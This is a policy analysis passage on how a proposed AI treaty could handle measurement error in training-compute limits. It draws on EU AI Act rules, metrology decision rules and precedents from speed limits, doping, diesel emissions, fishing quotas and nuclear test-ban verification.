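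The timetable also leaves little time for technical work. Re-running 6% of a seventeen-day training run would take about ten days on a cluster a tenth the size. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting against a suspected violator, but a careful recount might take longer than states are willing to wait.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. With that notification, it can argue that the model should exceptionally be left out of the systemic-risk category. This procedure addresses the model's risk rather than its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision, let it respond and give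 it access to the file.

A dispute about the count itself would more likely start with a developer that never notified the Commission because its own total was below the threshold. The Commission can demand information, classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A treaty modelled on the draft would have no such court, but it could still include the right to see the file and answer a draft finding.

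### Rulings before a run starts

A developer planning to use a new training method could avoid some disputes by asking the technical body how the computation will count before it commits any chips. Under Article VIII of the draft, a division of the technical body already answers questions from researchers, organisations and governments about which research is restricted, but there is no equivalent for the counting rule. The EU's AI Office invites developers to contact it early about compliance, but the guidelines don't make its advice binding.

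The draft's list of approved techniques would be a natural place for these rulings, because the technical body already has to examine a new method before adding it. The body could attach a counting rule to each entry. For example, the entry for a form of reinforcement learning could specify whether discarded attempts count.

A ruling could also remove some of the measurement error. The developer could first test the method in a 10^21 FLOP run, which is too small to need declaring, while inspectors measured the operations. If they found 7.5 operations per weight per token, the technical body could approve that figure in place of the usual six. The full run's count would then depend only on the number of weights and tokens, as long as features that affect the ratio, such as text length, stayed the same.

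Developers would have to reveal new methods to a technical body that shares its information with both Washington and Beijing. Either government could also veto a ruling that helped the other's companies. And a ruling is of little use if the body can reverse it halfway through a training run, so a treaty should let developers rely on the ruling they received as long as they described their method accurately.

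## What should follow when the margin of error crosses the limit?

Even after a careful recount, the technical body may estimate that a training run used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, with a margin of error that extends below the limit of 10^24. To judge such a run, the body needs a decision rule, which sets out how to account for measurement error when deciding whether something meets a requirement. Laboratories have the same problem when they test products against a legal maximum, and they have standard ways of dealing with it.

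The MIRI draft has neither a decision rule nor a standard of proof. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, warns that a simple acceptance criterion is not a valid decision rule on its own. The same measurement can pass with a narrow margin and fail with a wider one, so ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of such bodies, expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures. If negotiators waited for the first close case, they would already know which rule suited their side.

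### Three decision rules

The main international guide on the subject, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106; International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), describes three rules that a treaty could adopt.

Under simple acceptance, the technical body would find a breach whenever the estimate exceeded 10^24, without allowing for the margin of error. This is also called "shared risk" because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. For an estimate right at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

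The other two rules use a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the decision changes. Under guarded rejection, the body would find a breach only if the estimate exceeded the limit by at least the guard band. Authorities often choose this rule when they want clear evidence before penalising someone, as with speeding tickets. Under guarded acceptance, the body would accept a run as lawful only if the estimate was below the limit by at least the guard band.

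With a given measuring method, a guard band makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. In an OIML example, 10 of every 100 resistors a factory makes don't meet the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band reduces the share of bad resistors among those shipped to about 1%, but the factory rejects 16 of every 100, and 7 of those are good.

The guide applies only to quantities with essentially one true value, so a guard band can't settle a dispute about whether synthetic data counts. The guide also assumes that the people measuring have corrected every significant systematic error they know of.

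### The numbers for a limit of 10^24

Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 15% on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.16 of the true figure, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A logarithmic scale suits training compute because the formulas for estimating it multiply several uncertain quantities.

To find the chance that a run was lawful, the technical body first divides the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the limit by the standard error. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^24 is ln(1.1)/0.15, or about 0.64, standard errors above the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the run, there is about a 26% chance that the true figure is below the limit.

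The same calculation in reverse gives the estimate needed for any level of confidence.

| Confidence required | To find a breach, the estimate must be at least | To confirm compliance, it must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.13 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^23 |
| 90% | 1.21 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| 95% | 1.28 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 99% | 1.42 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| 99.9% | 1.59 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

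At 95% confidence, the technical body could not say whether a run was above or below the limit if its estimated compute fell between 7.8 × 10^23 and 1.28 × 10^24. Better measurement that cut the standard error to 5% would narrow this range to between 9.2 × 10^23 and 1.09 × 10^24.

### When developers aim just below the limit

The 26% figure is based only on the measurement, but the technical body would also know that many developers under a ban aim just below the limit. OIML warns that wrong decisions become more common when a process produces many items close to a limit, and gives a formula for combining a measurement with what the inspector knew beforehand. The formula averages the two, weighting each by one over its squared standard error.

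For example, past inspections might show that developers' true totals cluster around 9.5 × 10^23, with a spread of 5%. That spread is a third of the measurement's, so the prior information gets nine times the weight. Combining it with a measurement of 1.1 × 10^24 gives a best estimate of about 9.6 × 10^23, and the chance that the run was lawful rises from 26% to 78%.

A rival state would object that this calculation assumes developers are honest. A fairer test includes some who cheat. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 90 used 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and 10 used 1.5 × 10^24. The table shows how many the technical body would misjudge on average under each rule, with a 15% standard error and guard bands set for 95% confidence.

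| Rule | Estimate above which a run fails | Lawful runs that fail (of 90) | Unlawful runs that pass (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 7.8 × 10^23 | 81 | 0 |
| Simple acceptance | 10^24 | 33 | 0 |
| Guarded rejection | 1.28 × 10^24 | 2 | 1 or 2 |

Guarded rejection does best here because the cheating runs are far over the limit. But about a fifth of the runs it rejects are lawful, and a run with an estimate of exactly 1.28 × 10^24 is more than twice as likely to be lawful as unlawful. The 95% confidence in the earlier table holds only when the technical body has no other information.

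Such information would be hard to write into a treaty, since the technical body would have to assign a number to each state's honesty. A rule based on the estimate alone still provides a useful guarantee. If the 15% figure is right, a run at or below the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing an estimate above 1.28 × 10^24, whatever the inspectors believe about the developer.

### The European Commission's 30% margin

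The European Commission lets developers use any method of estimating training compute that they judge accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". It allows this margin because precise figures can be difficult to get, for example when a developer has to estimate compute before training ends. Developers must document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

If a report just meets this standard, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported one. The report therefore shows that a model is below the threshold only if the reported figure is less than about 0.77 times the threshold (1/1.3), and that the model is above it only if the figure is more than about 1.43 times the threshold (1/0.7). Figures in between are ambiguous. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the ambiguous range is about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

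If the margin were instead 30% of the true figure, reports from 0.7 to 1.3 times the threshold would be ambiguous, so a report of 1.35 × 10^25 would be clearly over the threshold rather than uncertain. A treaty that borrowed the 30% margin would need to specify which figure it is a percentage of. It would also need a confidence level, which the Commission doesn't give. If developers had to be 95% sure of being within 30%, the standard error would be about 15%, as in the example above.

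The Commission's 30% margin sets how accurate a compute estimate must be, and does not let a developer exceed the threshold by that amount. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25, the estimate is within the margin, but the model is still over the threshold.

A developer may also be unsure whether it has to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues ask for more clarity on what counts as "reasonable certainty" that a model will exceed the threshold. If a developer forecasts 9.5 × 10^24 with a 15% standard error, there is a 37% chance the true total will be above 10^25. In the EU, the developer can notify anyway, but under a ban somebody has to decide whether the run may go ahead.

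### Who should bear the doubt?

The first argument for resolving doubt against the developer is that it keeps the logs, decides how carefully to measure utilisation and can stop training early. Guarded rejection can also favour developers with poor records if the guard band widens with the error in each case. At 95% confidence, a developer whose records leave a 5% standard error would be in breach from an estimate of 1.09 × 10^24, while one whose records leave a 30% error would not be in breach until its estimate reached 1.64 × 10^24.

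The possible harm is also much greater than in most measurement disputes. Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and that nobody knows where the point of no return is. On that view, it is better to stop many harmless runs than to miss a dangerous one.

But a false finding of breach could do serious damage too. Because of the draft's presumption about intent, a state that had done nothing wrong could face sanctions or, as a last resort, force. That state might stop sharing records or leave the treaty. Rivals could also exploit a rule that treated every doubtful count as a violation.

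Guarded acceptance would burden developers even without accusations. A developer that wanted a 95% chance of getting an estimate below 7.8 × 10^23 would have to stop training at about 6.1 × 10^23, leaving 39% of its allowance unused. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, its model would make about 8% more prediction errors than one trained up to the limit.

The argument from irreversible harm is weaker when the estimate is close to the limit. If the estimate is 1.1 × 10^24 and nothing else is known, there is only about a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 1.41 × 10^24. All three rules would catch a run at ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues also chose 10^24 because they expect models trained at that scale with current algorithms not to be dangerous, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. ILAC notes that a limit that already includes a guard band generally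 doesn't need another. However, the draft's buffer will shrink if algorithms improve, so drafters couldn't rely on it indefinitely.

How far to shift the decision line depends on the relative harm of a false accusation and a missed breach, which OIML treats as a business or policy decision. If a false accusation is ten times as harmful as a missed breach, the technical body should find a breach only when it is at least 91% sure, which requires an estimate of about 1.22 × 10^24. If a missed breach is ten times as harmful, the line falls to 8.2 × 10^23.

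Under guarded rejection, a developer could deliberately exceed the limit by a small amount and probably avoid a finding. A developer that trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would have only a 16% chance of an estimate above 1.28 × 10^24. If it did this five times and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one finding would rise to 57%.

A fixed guard band would remove the reward for keeping poor records. ILAC describes anti-doping rules that base the margin on a maximum acceptable uncertainty, so a less precise laboratory doesn't get a wider margin. A treaty could likewise base its guard band on a 15% standard error for every developer. A developer whose records left a larger error would have to let inspectors measure the run more closely or accept the extra risk of an adverse finding.

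### Closer inspection before punishment

The choice is easier if the treaty separates permission to train from findings of violation. A developer who is refused permission loses some training, while one found in violation can face sanctions, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a finding of violation.

Testing laboratories already use results between pass and fail. ILAC describes a scheme with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The table adapts this scheme to the treaty example. The probabilities assume that the measurement is the only evidence, and the responses are suggestions.

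| Estimate | Result | Chance of a breach | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.8 × 10^23 | Pass | Under 5% | Routine monitoring |
| 7.8 × 10^23 to 10^24 | Conditional pass | 5–50% | Itemised account and checks on the largest source of error |
| 10^24 to 1.28 × 10^24 | Conditional fail | 50–95% | No further training of the model until an independent recount |
| Above 1.28 × 10^24 | Fail | Over 95% | Formal finding of breach, after the developer has had a chance to respond |

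Food inspectors use a similar sequence for nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some animals but that farmers may not use to speed up growth. In OIML's example, the threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre and the guard band is 0.37. A sample at 2.37 or above counts only as suspect, and the laboratory then runs a confirmation test. The European Commission also has steps it can take between requesting information and imposing a fine. It can evaluate a model, demand safety measures or order a recall.

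For graded responses to work, the draft's presumption about intent would have to apply only to a fail. Otherwise a conditional fail would carry much the same accusation as a confirmed breach. The treaty would also need a default for cases that remain unclear after the recount. Even with a 5% standard error, a second estimate of 1.03 × 10^24 would leave a 28% chance that the run was lawful. The technical body could then record no violation but forbid further training of that model, so that the developer couldn't build on a run that may have exceeded the limit.

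Closer inspection could become routine, though. With a 15% standard error, about 88% of lawful runs at 9.5 × 10^23 would get a conditional pass or conditional fail. If many developers sized their runs close to the limit, inspectors would have to investigate nearly all of those runs.

Inspectors could avoid much of this work by measuring during the run. The draft lets them require changes to a run before they approve it, so they could approve a planned run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the condition that the developer pauses it at an estimated 7.8 × 10^23. By then they would have weeks of data on how many operations each training step takes. If those data reduced the standard error to 3%, inspectors could be 95% sure of compliance up to about 9.5 × 10^23, and the developer could finish the run as planned.

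## What have tolerances done to other numerical legal limits?

A tolerance affects what people do as well as what inspectors decide, because anyone who knows how much excess the authorities will ignore can plan around it. Speed limits, doping thresholds, car emission standards and fishing rules have all had tolerances for long enough that people have responded to them. One of these tolerances seems to have done little harm, but European Commission officials blamed the one in fishing rules for hidden overfishing.

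### Speed limits

German police deduct 3 km/h from speed readings up to 100 km/h, and 3% from higher readings, to allow for possible error in the measuring device. If a camera records 58 km/h on a street with a limit of 50, the police treat the driver's speed as 55. A reading of 54 becomes 51, which is still an offence, so the deduction covers only the device's error.

British police chiefs publish a looser margin. Their guidance suggests acting from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 zone and 79 mph in a 70 zone. Cameras are more accurate than that, so part of the margin is a concession to drivers. The guidance also lets officers act at lower speeds, so a driver at 33 mph in a 30 zone is probably safe from a fine but has no legal protection.

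A driver who knows the guidance can cruise at 78 mph on a motorway. The effect of a tolerance on how fast people drive is hard to measure because governments tend to change it along with other parts of enforcement. When the Australian state of Victoria cut its tolerance in 2002, it was also running its cameras for longer and toughening its penalties, so any later change in drivers' speeds could have had several causes.

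### Doping thresholds

Some drugs are banned in sport only above a certain concentration. For salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the threshold at 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Laboratories report an adverse finding only above a higher decision limit of 1,200.

The gap between the salbutamol threshold of 1,000 and the decision limit of 1,200 is a guard band. WADA accepts a standard error of at most 100 from any laboratory measuring the drug. For 95% confidence, the guard band has to be 1.645 times that, or about 165, which would put the decision limit at 1,165. WADA rounds decision limits up to the second significant figure, according to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, so the limit becomes 1,200. The rounding raises the confidence from 95% to about 98%.

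*Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances*, a 2012 article in *Bioanalysis*, explains that WADA's rules aim to harmonise results between its accredited laboratories. WADA's Executive Committee can revise the technical document that contains the decision limits, so WADA can shrink the margins as instruments improve without changing the thresholds.

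Athletes probably don't treat 1,200 as the new limit. The concentration in urine varies between people and with the time since the last dose, so nobody can reliably aim for 1,150. The rules also cap the inhaled dose, with no margin. An athlete above the decision limit can still try to show, in a controlled study, that a permitted dose produced the result.

### Diesel cars

The EU's Euro 6 standard limits nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Many cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted far more on the road, so the EU added a road test with portable equipment. The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor" (DieselNet, *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits*, 2018). In 2016 the European Commission set this factor at 2.1 for a transitional period and 1.5 after that, which allowed 168 and then 120 milligrams per kilometre.

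The Commission justified the factors by statistical and technical uncertainty. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* describes them as a concession that followed industry lobbying and gave manufacturers time to adapt. The arithmetic supports BusinessGreen's description of the first factor. The second factor allowed for portable equipment reading up to 50% too high. Even with that much error, a car measured at 168 milligrams would be emitting 112, which is 40% over the legal limit.

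Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted polluting traffic, challenged the factors in court and won in December 2018. The court's press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), explains that the Commission had no power to change the 80-milligram limit by applying corrections, because the limit was an essential element of the legislation. The judges added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

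In January 2022 the EU's Court of Justice set that judgment aside on appeal. It held that the road limits did not stop the cities from restricting traffic, so the cities had no standing to sue. It never decided whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

By then the margin was already shrinking. The 2016 rules required the Commission to review the portable equipment's error every year, and the Commission cut the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.10 for new models from 2023. Those models now have a road limit of 88 milligrams.

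A treaty that let its technical body set tolerances freely would risk the same dispute. Under the MIRI draft, any lasting change to the limit needs the Executive Council's approval. If the technical body could set a "measurement factor" of 2.1, it could more than double the limit without that approval. The treaty could prevent this by stating how to calculate the tolerance from measured error and capping the result.

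### Fishing logbooks

Skippers in the EU estimate the weight of each species on board and enter it in a logbook. Port staff weigh the fish after landing, and the law allows some difference between the two figures. In 2004 the tolerance was 8% for certain stocks, including cod and hake under recovery plans.

Fishing groups objected that nobody could estimate that well at sea. MRAG's *Margin of Tolerance* (2007), a study for the British government, put independent observers on five trips. Like the skippers, they estimated catches by counting crates and multiplying by the vessel's standard weight per crate. Of 54 catches of at least 50 kilograms, the skippers estimated 20 (37%) to within 8% of the landed weight, and the observers did no better. Even a 20% margin would have covered only 74% of the skippers' estimates.

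The errors were also more often too low than too high. Skippers were too low by more than 8% in 27 cases and too high by more than 8% in seven, and the observers' figures split the same way. This doesn't clear the skippers of cheating. The observers had no reason to under-report, but they relied on the skippers' crate weights, so they would have repeated any bias in them. The sample was also small, and MRAG did not choose the trips at random.

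When a tolerance is smaller than the measurement error, the enforcer ends up choosing whom to punish. Before a general 10% margin took effect, the NFFO, a British fishermen's federation, complained in *10% Margin of Tolerance from 1st January* that the fate of thousands of fishermen would depend on the authorities' discretion. It described how the authorities prosecuted a Grimsby skipper over a wrong estimate for plaice, although his producer organisation had plenty of plaice quota left.

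The Baltic had the opposite problem. Trawlers there catch herring and sprat together and often land them unsorted. In 2016 the EU widened the Baltic's 10% margin by applying it to a vessel's total catch instead of to each species. IUU Watch's *Pelagic trawlers report false catch figures and undermine sustainable management* reports that one group of trawlers declared their catches as 56% herring when inspectors found 27%. The table applies different margins to a 100-tonne catch with those proportions, assuming the rest was sprat (44 tonnes in the logbook, 73 in reality).

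| Margin | Permitted error for sprat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of each species | 4 or 7 tonnes, depending on which figure the 10% refers to | Breach |
| 10% of the total catch (Baltic, from 2016) | Any, if the total is right | Allowed |
| 10% of the total catch, applied to each species (approved ports, from 2024) | 10 tonnes | Breach |

Confidential Commission papers, quoted in The Guardian's *‘Phenomenal loophole’ in quotas could lead to massive overfishing*, attributed "huge misreporting" to the Baltic margin. In samples from one country, vessels under-reported sprat by 78% and over-reported species without quotas by 819%. In samples from another, they under-reported herring by 36% and sprat by 63%.

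The margin was only one cause of the misreporting. FishSec's *The 20 year Baltic Sea scandal* (2019) dates the problem to long before 2016 and cites inspections that found discrepancies in 15 of 29 catches. But the total-catch margin let a vessel misstate its mix of species without breaking the logbook rule. False logbooks also distort the scientific models that the EU uses to set quotas.

France had tried something similar on its own. According to the campaign group BLOOM, a French government circular of 2015 let the country's tuna fleet in the Indian Ocean exceed the EU's margin for each species. The Commission opened an infringement procedure in 2021. The industry group Europêche argues in *EU’s control regulation threatens French tuna purse seine fleet with extinction* that the 10% margin should apply to the whole catch because crews have too little time to tell similar species of tuna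 apart.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) reformed the rules, and the new margins took effect in July 2024. In the current text on EUR-Lex, the general margin is still 10% for each species, but it is 20% for quantities of up to 100 kilograms. For certain unsorted catches, including herring, sprat and tropical tuna, a vessel that lands in an approved port can be wrong about each main species by up to 10% of the total catch.

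This last margin is generous for species that make up a small part of the catch. If a 100-tonne catch includes 2 tonnes of a species, the logbook figure for that species could be anything from zero to 12 tonnes. If the catch included 1.9 tonnes of it, just under the 2% cut-off for a main species, the permitted error would be only half a tonne.

Neither side is satisfied so far. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Denmark* (2023), the Danish government regretted that fishers could not reasonably meet the margins. In May 2026, the European Parliament's *The multiannual plan for the Baltic Sea and ways forward* (2026) listed misreporting as an ongoing issue in the Baltic.

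### Does the tolerance become the new limit?

The tolerance became the effective limit for diesel cars as a matter of law, because a model that passed the road test at 168 milligrams was legal to sell. The same is plausibly true of speed limits on British motorways. But the skippers and observers in MRAG's study missed the 8% margin more often than they met it, so they can hardly have been aiming for its edge. People tend to use up a tolerance when they can control the quantity closely and gain from exceeding the limit.

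AI developers under a ban would meet both conditions. They choose the size of a run in advance, and a bigger run usually gives a better model. If a treaty set a limit of 10^24 FLOP and published a 10% tolerance, some developers would plan runs of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Drafters who expect developers to use up the tolerance can allow for it by setting the limit at 9.1 × 10^23, which keeps the largest runs to about 10^24. The more serious problem is that a developer who deliberately uses up the tolerance leaves none of it to cover measurement error. If the limit is 10^24 with a 10% tolerance and a run's true total is 1.1 × 10^24, about half of all honest recounts will come out above the tolerance, and the technical body will face the same disputes the tolerance was meant to prevent.

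A treaty could avoid this by applying the tolerance only to the inspectors' recount. The developer's own plan and declaration would have to stay at or below 10^24. The tolerance would protect a developer that declared 9.8 × 10^23 if inspectors then counted 1.05 × 10^24, but not one whose internal plan showed 1.05 × 10^24.

Keeping the tolerance secret might also discourage drift, since nobody could plan around it, but secrecy works better for a police force than for rival states. If Washington or Beijing could decide case by case which small excesses to overlook, each would suspect the other of favouring its own companies, and the French circular suggests that the suspicion would sometimes be right. A published tolerance that the parties set jointly leaves less room for favouritism and suspicion.

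The Baltic case also shows that a tolerance has to apply to the same quantity as the limit. Suppose a data centre declares four runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, and inspectors check only that the facility's total is within 10% of 3.6 × 10^24. The developer could instead carry out one run of 2.7 × 10^24 and three of 3 × 10^23. The total would still match exactly, even though one run was nearly three times the limit.

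The margin should be narrower for a developer that uses it repeatedly. With a 15% standard error, a single recount of 1.1 × 10^24 is weak evidence of a breach. But if twenty runs by one developer average 1.1 × 10^24 on recount, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is only about 3.4%. If every run was within the limit, the chance of an average that high is less than 1 in 400. A treaty could therefore apply one tolerance to each run and a smaller one to a developer's average over several years. Inspectors would first have to rule out an error in their method that affects all the recounts, like the error in the crate weights that skippers and observers both used.

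### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a stated range or procedure that protects a party from being found in breach. A published tolerance is a safe harbour by range, because it protects any party whose count falls inside it, whatever method produced the count. A safe harbour by procedure protects a party that followed an approved method in good faith, even if the result later turns out to be wrong.

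At the EU's approved fishing ports, a vessel gets a wider margin for its logbook estimate only if it accepts closer measurement. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1474* (2024), a port in the EU normally needs cameras covering the landing and weighing, a weighbridge or weighing crane, and equipment for taking impartial samples. Officials, accredited independent weighers or other authorised people must monitor the weighing of every catch that uses the wider margin. The logbook estimate can be less accurate because a better measurement will soon replace it. The European Commission must remove any port that no longer meets the conditions from the list, and each country must keep its list of eligible vessels up to date.

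For a training run, the procedure could be a counting method that the technical body approved in advance, such as the earlier example of 7.5 operations per weight per token. Suppose a developer's run comes to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP by this method. A year later, better measurements show that the true figure was 8 operations, so the run took 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP and was over the limit. With a procedural safe harbour, the developer would not be in breach, but its next run would have to use the new figure.

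Protecting developers that follow an approved method gives them less reason to drift upward than a range does. They still have to stay under 10^24 by that method, and they can't know in advance whether a later correction will raise or lower their count. They are also protected only if they keep good records.

A developer could still abuse the procedure if it knew that the approved method undercounted its model's training compute, for instance because the counters on its chips consistently showed more operations than the formula. To act in good faith, a developer would therefore have to report such discrepancies, and it would lose its protection if it concealed them. Inspectors could check by comparing the developer's internal utilisation figures with the ones it declared.

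## How have arms control treaties handled slight or uncertain breaches of a number?

Rival states have to agree on what to do when one of them seems to have gone slightly over a limit, usually without a court to decide, whereas a government can enforce the tolerances it sets for its own drivers or fishing boats. The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of their own numerical caps. It took sixteen years to enter into force, partly because American senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. Inspectors could measure far more precisely under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but its parties still had to decide what to count.

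### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the negotiators were instructed to agree on a text that left the number blank for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle at their summit.

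Even the unit of yield, the kiloton, was ambiguous. It originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but experiments gave different values for TNT's energy, and "ton" could mean three different weights. American scientists redefined the kiloton as 10^12 calories, and the Soviet Union used the same figure. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the two countries might still have counted yield slightly differently, because only energy released promptly is included and there was no accepted definition of "prompt".

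A companion treaty, signed in 1976, covered peaceful nuclear explosions. It allowed several explosions at once, with a limit of 150 kilotons for each and 1,500 kilotons combined. The combined limit resembles the facility-wide cap on training suggested earlier.

### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion produces seismic waves that stations thousands of kilometres away can record. Seismologists measured the first waves to arrive, called P waves, and converted their size to a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then worked out the yield from a second formula:

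magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants *a* and *b* came from American and French tests of known yield. The bias correction adjusted for differences in the rock at other test sites, and much of the argument about Soviet compliance was over how large the correction should be.

The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there therefore measured about 0.3 to 0.4 higher on the magnitude scale than an identical one in Nevada.

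That is a large error in yield. The US government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment gives a formula for another type of wave. In that formula, magnitude rises by about 0.76 for a tenfold increase in yield at around 150 kilotons. If P waves behaved similarly, an uncorrected offset of 0.35 would make a 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 430 kilotons. Correcting by only 0.25 would still make it look like one of about 200 kilotons.

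Most of the evidence for the offset was indirect. For example, seismologists compared P waves with waves that travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. When the surface waves were the same size, explosions in North America produced smaller P waves than explosions in Eurasia. Scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

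Officials usually described the remaining uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The table compares that figure with those for other methods. The last column converts each factor to a standard error on a logarithmic scale, the measure used earlier for compute.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons | Standard error |
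|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as officials described it | 2 | 75–300 | 35% |
| Seismic, combining several types of wave | 1.5–1.6 | 100–225, using 1.5 | 21%, using 1.5 |
| The same, after calibrating the test site | 1.3 | 115–195 | 13% |
| On-site measurement of the shock wave | 1.3 | 115–195 | 13% |
| Chemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 | 136–165 | 5% |

The 15% standard error assumed earlier for compute is therefore close to what the best seismic methods could achieve at a calibrated site.

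Combining methods reduced uncertainty because their random errors were independent. For tests in Nevada, three types of seismic measurement had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 on their own, while a weighted average had a factor of 1.33. Averaging did not remove an error in the bias correction, because that error was systematic.

### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. It noted that a 1977 change in the bias correction had lowered the official estimates. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

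One argument for this finding was that several Soviet tests had produced larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons. The argument depended on the bias correction. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces yield estimates for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, made by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues. With a correction of 0.35, P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. For two of the tests, the researchers could also use surface waves, which lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150.

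The other argument was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the signing, suggesting that the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then abandoned it. But testing there had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from an Arctic site. It also later offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakh site. A state that had been cheating would have had good reason not to make that offer, since calibration would improve the estimates of its past tests.

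The accusation looked weaker still when all the tests were considered together. With a smaller bias correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way. A state that obeys a limit but tests right up to it should expect some estimates above it. If a state carries out twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the uncertainty is a factor of two, there is a 92% chance that at least one estimate will be 225 kilotons or higher. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

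Defense Department officials told senators in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or lower. The chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are random and independent, so a cheating state can't predict them. If the correction for bias had been too large, every estimate would have been too low, and a state that knew this could have exploited it repeatedly. Calibration therefore did more to prevent cheating than a small reduction in random error would have.

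The study compared the problem to that of a police officer who ignores radar readings slightly over the speed limit, and suggested that a violation would be likely only if the estimate reached about 180 to 190 kilotons. At 95% confidence, the guarded rejection rule described earlier would require a similar estimate, about 187 kilotons, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, and about 270 kilotons with a factor of two. None of the six estimates by Sykes and colleagues reached even the lower figure.

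### One or two slight breaches a year

The two governments had foreseen that a test might accidentally exceed the limit. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side suggested a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, and the two sides discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. They agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

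This understanding covered errors in predicting a test's yield, whereas the later accusations stemmed from errors in estimating the yield afterward. Designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be, so one meant to yield 145 kilotons might yield 155. The understanding excused such accidents, but it gave no rule for a possibly lawful test that seismologists estimated at 170 kilotons. It also did not define "slight" or specify who would decide whether a breach was intentional.

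The allowance was fairly generous. The Soviet Union carried out roughly fifteen tests a year in this period, so two breaches a year would have been about one test in eight. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a state could use the allowance deliberately and blame the result on a bad prediction. It advised drafters against setting a limit where tests slightly above it would be especially valuable.

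### Measuring each other's tests

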